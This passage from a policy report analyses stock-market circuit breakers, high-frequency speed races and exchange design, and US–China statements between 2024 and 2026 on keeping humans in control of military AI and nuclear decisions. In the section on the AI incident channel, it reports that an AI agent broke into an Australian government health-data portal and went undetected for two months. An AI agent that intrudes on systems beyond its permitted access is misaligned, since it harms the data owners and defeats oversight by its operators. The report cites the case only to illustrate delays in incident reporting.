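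It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May, measuring how much quoted prices changed from one second to the next. The changes were unusually large before the halts, but soon after trading resumed they shrank to about the level of the other turbulent days. The opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as many shares as a normal January opening. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm.

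That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Halts occur when volatility is extreme, and extreme volatility often subsides by itself, so a comparison of before and after would make almost any such measure look effective. For 16 March the "before" period was a single second. The group was also judging the exchanges' own system. Bauguess viewed the first two halts favourably at the time, because prices had been in free fall and then began to move in both directions, but acknowledged that nobody could see what would have happened without them.

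*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, describes a study with a similar weakness. The study used detailed trade and quote data on shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. After the halts, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information. The two groups of shares behaved alike, which suggests that index funds were not driving the results. But trading had halted in both groups, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the halt. A less favourable finding was that the firms that supply standing orders were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

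*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* goes further towards isolating the effect of the halts by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The study found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Exchanges differed significantly in when they reopened. The initial volatility need not contradict the working group's finding that volatility settled down later in the day. Together the findings suggest that a halt brings in buyers but makes prices more volatile when trading first resumes.

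It is an open question whether anybody needs a 15-minute halt. Connault pointed out that long halts are for people, since computers can run an auction much faster. He saw batches of orders disappear together when nothing else was happening in the market. This looked like people intervening, but he could not be sure.

### Does a halt attract the fall it is meant to stop?

The most serious objection to halts is the magnet effect, in which traders may rush to sell as a halt approaches and so bring it on. Suppose an investor who must sell today expects to gain 1% by waiting an hour, but to lose 4% if a halt comes first. Waiting pays only if the chance of a halt is below 20%. If the halt would close the market for the day and cost the investor 9%, waiting pays only if the chance is below 10%. Everyone who sells early also pushes the price closer to the threshold and makes waiting riskier for the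 rest, the same feedback Schelling described in reciprocal fear between armed opponents.

In a model that Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published in 1994, traders who fear a halt bring their orders forward, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models investors who borrow to buy shares. These investors hold fewer shares in advance because they could not sell during a halt. Prices are lower as a result, and volatility rises steeply near the threshold that triggers a halt.

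Other theoretical work supports halts. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) explain that informed buyers may stay away from a falling market because they don't know what price their orders will get. A halt followed by an auction can bring them back. This works best when panic or a shortage of cash has driven prices down. If prices are falling because of real news, a halt only delays the adjustment.

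China provides the best-known case for the magnet effect. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first trading day, 4 January, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rules that night. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped, but they offer this only as a possible explanation because the market was already under stress when the rules began.

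The design made a rush more likely because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave everyone unable to trade until the next day. The American halts of October 1997 had the same features in a milder form. The two thresholds were close together and the second closed the market, which people in the industry later thought might have added to the selling after the first halt. The present American rules leave six percentage points between the first two thresholds, and the second stops trading for only 15 minutes.

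In 2016 a committee advising the SEC cited China as a reason to raise the first American threshold from 7% back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold of 13%. The group also argued that the 7% level did not draw prices towards it, because they kept falling after every halt. This last argument is weak, because the magnet effect is a rush to trade before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the moments before halts and found that traders held back from aggressive trading instead of rushing.

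Still, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush of selling to build up. The market approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The 20% threshold remains untested, and the working group drew no conclusion about it. The theory predicts the strongest effect there because the market would close for the day. The evidence so far suggests that a short halt with widely spaced thresholds does not attract much selling, but there is very little evidence about a halt that prevents people from selling until the next day.

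### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea had eight market-wide halts between January and the end of July 2026, according to IANS's *Seoul Stocks Crash 8%, Circuit Breaker Halts Trading* (2026). Falls of 8% and 15% each trigger a 20-minute halt followed by a ten-minute auction, and a fall of 20% closes the market. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the halt of 28 July came after the main index had been down more than 8% for over a minute. Requiring a fall to last makes a momentary data error less likely to trigger a halt, though prices can fall further in the meantime.

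South Korea also has a "sidecar" rule, which temporarily restricts program trading (software buying or selling many shares together) when futures prices move too quickly. On 28 July sidecars took effect in early trading on both of the country's main markets, but the index still reached the 8% threshold soon after ten o'clock. The next day it fell more than 8% again, as investors doubted that spending on artificial intelligence would pay off, and individuals sold 1.37 trillion won more in shares than they bought. Slowing program trading is unlikely to stop a fall when investors themselves are just as eager to sell.

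The rule is meant to interrupt a fall, not prevent one, so eight halts in seven months do not mean that it failed. They do not establish a magnet effect either, because researchers would first need to compare the trading just before each halt with similar falls that had no threshold nearby.

### Venues and hours outside the rules

A trading halt in the United States does not bind exchanges in other countries, and a European exchange can halt trading in a share without stopping it elsewhere. European law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply on that venue or a related one. Guillaumie and colleagues examined what happens when only one venue stops, using halts from April to December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 securities on EU trading venues. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

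They also found what they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. When a security's main exchange halted it, smaller venues could continue trading, but their volume fell drastically because investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction. This suggests that a rival that stays open may gain less than expected, although anyone who has to sell on a nearly empty venue may still get a very bad price.

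American trading is also expanding beyond 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., the only hours that limit-up/limit-down covers. The SEC (2026) noted in January that private venues such as Blue Ocean already traded American shares at night. Several exchanges scheduled overnight sessions to begin at 9:00 p.m. on 6 December 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that overnight trading made up 0.8% of the total between April and June, up from 0.1% in 2021.

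The SEC approved a simpler price band for the hours from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The band uses two reference prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., and runs from 20% below the lower one to 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and last traded at $52, it can trade overnight between $40 and $62.40. The band stays fixed all night, so it limits how far the price can move but not how fast. Reaching the edge does not cause an automatic pause, but the listing exchange may declare a halt, which lasts for the rest of the overnight session.

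The exchanges copied the 20% figure from private venues and plan to replace the band once they have data. Nasdaq, writing for all of them, admitted that the band could keep some prices from adjusting to news, but argued that protection against absurd trades mattered more when so few people were trading. Because of the concern about news, the band ends at 4:00 a.m., before many companies publish their results. Trading continues from then until 9:30 without a price band or a market-wide halt.

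## Speed races between trading firms and rules that remove the reward for speed

Halts and price bands take effect only after prices have moved a long way. On an ordinary day, no rule slows the fastest trading firms, which spend heavily to act a few millionths of a second before their rivals. Some economists want to end this race by changing the rules of trading so that firms earn almost nothing from a tiny lead, without limiting anyone's speed.

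### How a stale price pays

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of SPY, the S&P 500 fund, at $500.05 each. The price of the E-mini jumps in Chicago, and a share of SPY is now worth $500.15. The offer has become stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while four other fast firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, that firm gains $100 and the market maker loses $100.

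Economists call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. All five firms saw the same public price at about the same moment, so the winner needed no private information. If the firms are equally fast, the market maker has only a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. It covers its expected losses by offering slightly worse prices to everyone, including a pension fund that doesn't need to trade quickly.

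Now suppose that four firms compete for stale prices worth $40 million a year. A new data link would save 100 microseconds (a microsecond is a millionth of a second) and cost each firm $6 million a year. Firms with equally fast links share the prize equally, and a firm with a slower link wins nothing. One firm's yearly profit then depends on what the other three do:

| | Others keep the old link | Others buy the new link |
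|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old link** | $10 million | $0 |
| **Buy the new link** | $34 million | $4 million |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. All four firms buy the link and end up with $4 million a year each, although each would have had $10 million if they had agreed to keep the old one. But a firm that broke such an agreement alone would gain $24 million.

### The price gap between Chicago and New York

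*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured such a race using exchange data on the E-mini and SPY from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute but hardly moved together over a millisecond, so brief gaps opened between them that arbitrage firms could exploit. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the typical profit per gap stayed about the same.

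Competition only raised the speed a firm needed to collect the profit, whereas in most businesses it would have used the profit up. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this one type of trade was worth about $75 million a year. They had chosen an unusually visible example, so their figure is a poor guide to the size of the problem across the whole market.

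One explanation for the race is that exchanges treat time as continuous and serve whoever comes first, a rule inherited from human trading floors. When people traded with each other, whoever came first was usually ahead by a noticeable margin. A computer applies the rule however small the margin, so one firm gets the entire reward even if all of them react to the same news with identical equipment.

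### An auction every tenth of a second

A proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and trades them together at a single price.

In the earlier example of the stale SPY offer, if the E-mini jumps 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval, the market maker has 60 milliseconds left to withdraw its offer, far more than its computers need. A buyer's order that arrives a few microseconds before the cancellation can't trade against the offer, because the exchange doesn't match any orders until the interval ends.

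Even if the market maker fails to cancel, the fastest buyer gets no priority, because the firms compete on price. Suppose three firms each want all 1,000 shares. A firm that bids $500.06 will lose to one that bids $500.10, so the bids rise towards the true value of $500.15. If all three bid $500.14, that becomes the auction price, and the market maker loses only a cent per share.

A faster firm still has some advantage just before the deadline. If a slow firm needs 200 microseconds to react and a fast one needs 100, the fast firm has an edge only when news arrives between 200 and 100 microseconds before the auction. That window is 0.1% of the interval between auctions. In the example of the four firms, the new link would therefore help a firm win at most 0.1% of the $40 million prize, or $40,000 a year, and no firm would pay $6 million for it.

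A batch auction is also much easier to police than a speed limit. To enforce a limit, an inspector would have to check every firm's cables, radio dishes, chips and software, and each firm would have a reason to hide improvements. To police the auction, a regulator only has to check from the exchange's records that it treats all orders from the same interval alike, so firms can keep their algorithms secret.

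An exchange can remove the reward for speed because it decides who gets the shares. Nobody has that control over which of two hostile ships fires first. The closest military equivalent is Schelling's preference for forces that can survive a first strike, because such forces also make striking first less valuable.

### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they show who won a race but not who lost. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. These included failed attempts to accept an offer that was gone or to cancel one that somebody had already taken. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used these failures to find races among 2.2 billion messages.

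The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up 22% of trading in these shares by value, and six firms won 82% of the races.

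The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money within a second in roughly a fifth of them. But there were so many races that they added up to a tax of about 0.53 basis points on trading outside them, or £53 on a £1 million purchase. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that removing latency arbitrage would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately. They estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

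The global figure is much less certain than the British one because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange to every stock market. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. The nine weeks also included the worldwide sell-off of 24 August 2015, which probably made races more common than in a calm period.

The London data show that latency arbitrage is widespread, at least in large British shares, although Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, had called this "a myth". The data also suggest that it matters little to ordinary savers, because half a basis point hardly affects a household's pension. It matters more to a large fund that trades constantly.

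### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

The American exchange IEX instead sends incoming messages through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. It delays outgoing messages by the same amount. IEX told the SEC that the delay would protect investors' orders from latency arbitrage.

The delay works because IEX applies it to traders' orders but not to itself. Delaying all traders equally would not, on its own, change which of them arrives first. Prices from other exchanges reach IEX's computers without passing through the coil, and the computers use them to adjust standing orders whose owners have asked for them to follow the market. Suppose a price rises elsewhere, and a fast firm's order reaches Secaucus 50 microseconds before IEX receives the new price. The order still needs 350 microseconds to pass through the coil, so IEX has 300 microseconds to raise the price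 of the standing order that the firm hoped to trade against.

A standing order with a fixed price gets no such help, because its owner's cancellation must pass through the same coil as the fast firm's order. IEX later added an order type called D-Limit, which the SEC (2020) approved in August 2020. A D-Limit order has a price limit, but IEX can move the order to a less exposed price when the exchange's computers predict that the market is about to change.

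Nasdaq, the NYSE and BATS all objected to IEX becoming a full exchange, and Nasdaq suggested that approval could face a legal challenge, according to Fortune (2016). The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016) records 474 comments. These rivals had a commercial interest in the outcome, but critics also found a flaw in the original design. IEX's own router, which sends customers' orders on to other exchanges, did not face the same delay as a competing broker. IEX changed the design in February 2016 so that both would have to wait. The trading firm Citadel opposed the application even after this change, Markets Media reported. Whoever runs such a delay can exempt its own business from it, so a rule of this kind needs checking on that point.

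Another objection concerned the rule that had let other exchanges ignore the NYSE's slowed prices in 2010. When the SEC (2016) approved IEX that June, it reinterpreted the rule so that exchanges must respect prices even if they are deliberately delayed by a very small amount. The economist Charles Jones, whom the SEC quoted, saw little reason to worry about a delay of 350 microseconds, according to CAIA, an association of investment professionals. Distances between exchanges already caused delays of that size.

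Within a year, some of the objectors were planning their own delays, WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reported. NYSE American, a sister exchange of the NYSE, adopted the same 350-microsecond delay.

The best evidence on the effects comes from IEX's gradual move of shares to its new exchange. IEX moved them alphabetically by ticker symbol, so for a while some shares had moved and others had not, for reasons unrelated to how they traded. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compared the two groups and found that trading costs fell on average after the move, and fell further in shares that had traded more heavily on IEX before.

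It's less clear that the delay caused the fall. IEX had already been running as a private trading venue, and becoming an exchange also meant its rivals had to respect its prices. Hu, who worked at the SEC when Markets Media reported the results, called the evidence preliminary. A delay on one exchange might also push the best-informed traders to other exchanges and raise trading costs there, which would offset some of the gain to investors.

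### Exchanges that sell speed

None of the large American exchanges has replaced its continuous market with batch auctions, although the savings to investors would seem to make them an attractive product to offer. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that the exchanges profit from the speed race.

American exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Their average fee in 2015 was about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade, because customers can easily switch to another exchange. But only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers or sell the fastest feed of Nasdaq's prices, and a firm that wants to win races on Nasdaq needs both. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from such services in 2015.

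In their model, an exchange that adopted auctions alone would attract all the trading, since its prices would no longer have to cover the losses from stale offers. It could charge a fee that captured part of that saving. But once a rival copied it, competition would drive the fee to zero, and neither exchange could still sell speed. The exchanges therefore face a prisoner's dilemma too, but in theirs cooperation keeps the speed race going.

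An exchange will keep its existing design if

ρD ≤ F.

*F* is an exchange's yearly income from selling speed, and *D* is what it would earn in a year as the only exchange with auctions. ρ is the share of the present value of all future years that falls in the period before anyone copies it. Suppose a large exchange earns $100 million a year from speed and would earn $400 million as the sole adopter. It would need ρ to be above 25%, which at an interest rate of 5% means almost six years without an imitator. A small exchange that would also earn $400 million as the sole adopter, but earns only $10 million from speed, would need about six months.

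The attempts so far fit this pattern, coming from newcomers such as IEX or from small exchanges. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed delaying orders that take a standing offer but not cancellations, which would have let market makers withdraw stale prices before other traders could act on them. Larger exchanges opposed the plan. The NYSE's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

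The model's prediction that a lone adopter would win all the trading is harder to accept. It depends on investors moving immediately to the cheapest exchange, but brokers choose where most orders go and may have other priorities. IEX's experience doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because its delay addresses only part of latency arbitrage.

A regulator could require every exchange to hold auctions. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in 2014 that she was wary of rules that prescribed the best trading speed and preferred to let exchanges experiment. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest a middle course, such as forbidding rivals to copy the first adopter for one or two years. In October 2019 the SEC moved slightly in this direction by inviting new designs, including batch auctions, for shares that trade rarely. It said it might let an exchange with a new design trade its own listed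 shares without competition from other exchanges.

Aoyagi (2021) gives a reason to be cautious about letting exchanges set their own delays. In the model, fast firms both make markets and trade against other firms' stale prices, and a longer delay can make them want to buy more speed. An exchange that sells speed might therefore choose a delay because it increases those sales. The result depends on the model's assumptions and concerns deliberate delays like IEX's. Batch auctions may not have this problem.

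### A delay for options in 2025

IEX has since extended its approach to options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Stale prices are a particular problem for options because one share can have hundreds of them, and their values all change when the share's price moves. The SEC approved the new market in September 2025, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025). IEX had applied eight months earlier and amended its proposal three times.

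IEX briefly delays incoming orders and quotes while it checks prices in the wider market. Registered market makers can choose a setting that uses this information to protect them from trading at stale prices.

The new market also weakens another reward for speed. On most stock exchanges, the earlier of two orders at the same price trades first, so firms race to join the queue. IEX's options market generally divides trades in proportion to order size, as some other options exchanges already did. If one firm offers 300 contracts and another offers 100 at the same price, a buyer of 40 gets 30 from the larger offer and 10 from the smaller, whichever arrived first. Ordinary customers' orders are filled before either firm's.

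## The US–China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have no common regulator, as American stock exchanges do, so any limit on how far they automate military decisions has to come from the two governments. So far they have issued only statements. In November 2024 their presidents endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later an American official announced that the two countries had reached a wider understanding about military AI, but it does not appear in China's published accounts of their meeting.

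### One sentence in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In this report's terms, that is a human checkpoint without a minimum delay. The White House also said that both leaders stressed the need to consider the risks and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". This wording is much looser, since almost any general would describe his own programme that way.

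The statement grew out of talks about AI rather than nuclear weapons. China had suspended nuclear arms-control consultations that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, Biden and Xi agreed to the AI talks near San Francisco in 2023, and officials held a first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

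Each government published its own account of the Lima meeting. The Chinese wording, as CCTV News repeated it in October 2026, closely matches the American and pairs the nuclear sentence with the same promise of prudence in military AI. The Chinese grammar is slightly ambiguous, and can mean either keeping humans in control of the decision or keeping to the decision that humans control the weapons. The difference probably doesn't matter much, since a person stays in charge under both readings.

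Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the sentence as an important first step by two nuclear powers towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had never made such a statement before. Sullivan's description was fairly modest and fits the facts, since nothing suggests that either government was planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

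### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Donald Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. The two sides adopted a new description of their relations, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The concrete result on AI was that the two governments agreed to resume discussions.

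Neither side was sure why the other wanted to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just announced AI partnerships with 28 countries. Such suspicion makes limits harder to agree on, because a government has a reason to refuse if it thinks its rival wants to slow down only because the rival is losing.

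On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, noted that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. The mechanism suited that position because it would not require anyone to slow down.

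Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI technologies under human control and work together against their misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). According to the list of results the White House published late the next evening, the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

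China confirmed both points within a day, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but the two accounts use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced an agreement by both sides to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua called it artificial intelligence. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that one government's report of what both have agreed needs checking against the other's.

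### An alert channel without published thresholds

The channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington. The red telephone was actually an encrypted telegraph link. The superpowers agreed to set it up in June 1963 and opened it that August, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

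The Cold War link carried whatever the two leaders chose to send. A channel for "incidents" also needs a shared idea of what counts as one, and Berkowitz found it unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Both points were still unclear in mid-November. The public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also uncertain when the channel opened. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it to be running by early October. A month later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

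Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American ship because of a software fault. If the channel covers the event, a Chinese official can quickly tell Washington that nobody ordered the shot. This could prevent the kind of escalation that followed when German crews bombed London by mistake in 1940. But Washington would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to send it. The explanation would be more convincing if the other drones had already stopped firing.

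The channel also can't help during a flash war, which may be over before a duty officer starts writing a message. It is most useful afterwards, when leaders are deciding whether to continue fighting.

An alert also depends on somebody noticing the problem. CCTV News reported that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. OpenAI found the intrusion in an August review and told Australia by email on 10 September. Australia is an American ally, and no military force was involved. If a company needs two months to find such an intrusion, a government acting in good faith can still fail to give the prompt warning it promised another government.

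A communication channel also needs someone to answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who declined the call. By the time of the Lima meeting the two militaries were talking again, including their theatre commanders, who run operations across a whole region. Contact between those commanders may be a better way to deal with a stray drone than a channel that a treasury secretary negotiated, unless the two are connected.

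### Shenzhen and the missing half of an agreement

Bessent raised expectations before the presidents' third meeting of the year. In a speech on 10 November, he said the new dialogue would let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

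Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

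China's account is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". A longer Chinese version from the state agency, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. It also covers fentanyl, telephone fraud and Taiwan, but includes no promise about military decisions.

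No joint text seems to exist. The only document both sides mention is an "action plan" for the relationship, which they have agreed to draw up. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

China's silence has several possible explanations. Xi may have considered his general remark about human control to be all he had agreed to, and Bessent may have added the military part. Or the presidents may have discussed military decisions, but Chinese officials may not have wanted to publish a commitment before their armed forces had worked out what it meant. China did publish the Lima sentence, which makes the omission more noticeable. Until a Chinese official repeats the Shenzhen pledge, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

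At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position is compatible with a bilateral understanding about weapons, but it makes a detailed agreement with inspectors look unlikely for now.

### What the nuclear sentence leaves out

Using a nuclear weapon involves several steps. Sensors detect something, someone identifies it, staff prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence clearly covers the leader's choice. But an AI system could interpret the satellite images, rank the targets and recommend a response, and both governments could still truthfully say that a person had decided.

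Early warning is the most important gap in the Lima statement, because the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983 was to judge whether an alarm was real, and a machine could take over that job without violating the statement.

Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, false alarms are ten times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being genuine. A president who hears that the system is right on 99.999% of days may conclude that the missiles are almost certainly real. The president would formally control the decision, but the software would have largely determined it.

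A recent case at sea shows how this can happen with conventional forces. In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that American forces had prepared to board the ship. According to CCTV News' account of the story, an officer reviewed the report again just before the operation and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot. People made every decision. The case supports the use of checkpoints, but the officer caught the error only because he asked where the information had come from.

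The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment than the Lima sentence, and China has endorsed only part of it. In a 2022 paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States made a similar commitment to keep a human in the loop in its nuclear posture review that year. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice, although each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical".

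| Statement | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Human control and involvement |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Xi in the Chinese accounts, Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | Human control |
| Bessent's first version, 2026 | Any military decision that AI makes | Human involvement |
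| Bessent's second version, 2026 | Major military actions | No autonomous AI |

The Lima sentence is also unclear about delegated authority. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The sentence permits this, since a commander is human. It does not settle whether a leader could order a computer to launch if it detects explosions in the capital and loses contact with the government. One could argue that the leader controlled that decision by giving the order. But the machine would judge whether the conditions had been met, perhaps years later and on bad data, so a reasonable reader would count this as a loss of human control.

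The commitment to human control over nuclear use does not cover conventional attacks, even those that could lead to nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If an automated American system selected and struck a DF-26 base without human approval, Chinese leaders might think the United States was destroying their nuclear forces. Both presidents would still have full control over nuclear use, but they would be making decisions in a crisis started by an automated strike.

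### What makes a military action "major"?

Bessent's statement covers conventional war, so it would matter more than the Lima sentence if both sides accepted it. But his versions of it differ in scope. A rule that a person must be involved in *any* military decision AI makes would cover a program that reorders spare parts, while a rule limited to *major* actions may exempt most of the fighting.

The exemption is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to prevent fast escalation. In a flash war between patrol drones, no commander would call a single shot a major military operation. A threshold based on the size of each action misses the danger, which comes from how quickly the actions follow one another.

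Officials could define a major action by its size, or by whether it hits another country's territory, risks many lives or threatens nuclear forces. The choice of test affects which actions count as major. Sinking an unmanned patrol boat kills nobody but might start a war, while a large strike on a militia in a desert might have little effect on relations between the powers.

"Involved" is just as vague. It covers an operator in the loop, who approves each target, but also one on the loop, who has three seconds to intervene. The wording about launching an operation requires even less. An officer could satisfy it by approving a week-long campaign at the start and leaving the machines to choose the targets.

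The loosest reading would let both countries keep every system they have, which may be part of its appeal. It would allow even the automatic missile defences on American warships, because a crew member switches them on. Treaty drafters would have to name such exceptions in a stricter rule.

### Russia and the rest of the world

Russia has joined neither the Western declaration of 2022 nor the Lima statement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise that only people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China partly did so six months later.

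Russia's reluctance matters because the country inherited a system that automates part of a nuclear response. *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how Soviet engineers built Perimeter in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once the leaders activated it in a crisis, the system monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. The designers had considered and rejected a version without the officers.

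Perimeter would probably satisfy the Lima wording, since people take the final step. But they would be junior officers, cut off from their superiors and dependent on sensors for everything they knew about the outside world, so their control could mean little. The system was still supposed to reduce haste, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Schelling made a similar argument about weapons that can survive a first strike.

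In late 2025, a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote did not cancel the promise of 2022, but it suggests that the United States would rather state its own policy than let other countries define it. A war started by a false alarm would also harm states without nuclear weapons, so they have good reason to want a say, but their votes cannot change how the nuclear powers build their systems.

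### Whether an unverified promise is worth anything

The case against these statements is that governments give up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Under present arrangements, no inspector will see the software and procedures that determine a person's role in a launch. A government could remove the person and repeat the Lima sentence at the next summit with little risk of being caught.

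Game theory strengthens the objection. In the assurance game, even a side that plans to be fast does better if its rival is slow, so it will promise restraint whether or not it means it. Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, argued in 1990 that promises therefore carry no information in this kind of game. But in experiments published in 2000, the economist Gary Charness found that messages did help players cooperate, at least when they sent the message before choosing what to do. Cooperation is harder to achieve between governments with armies than between volunteers playing for small sums.

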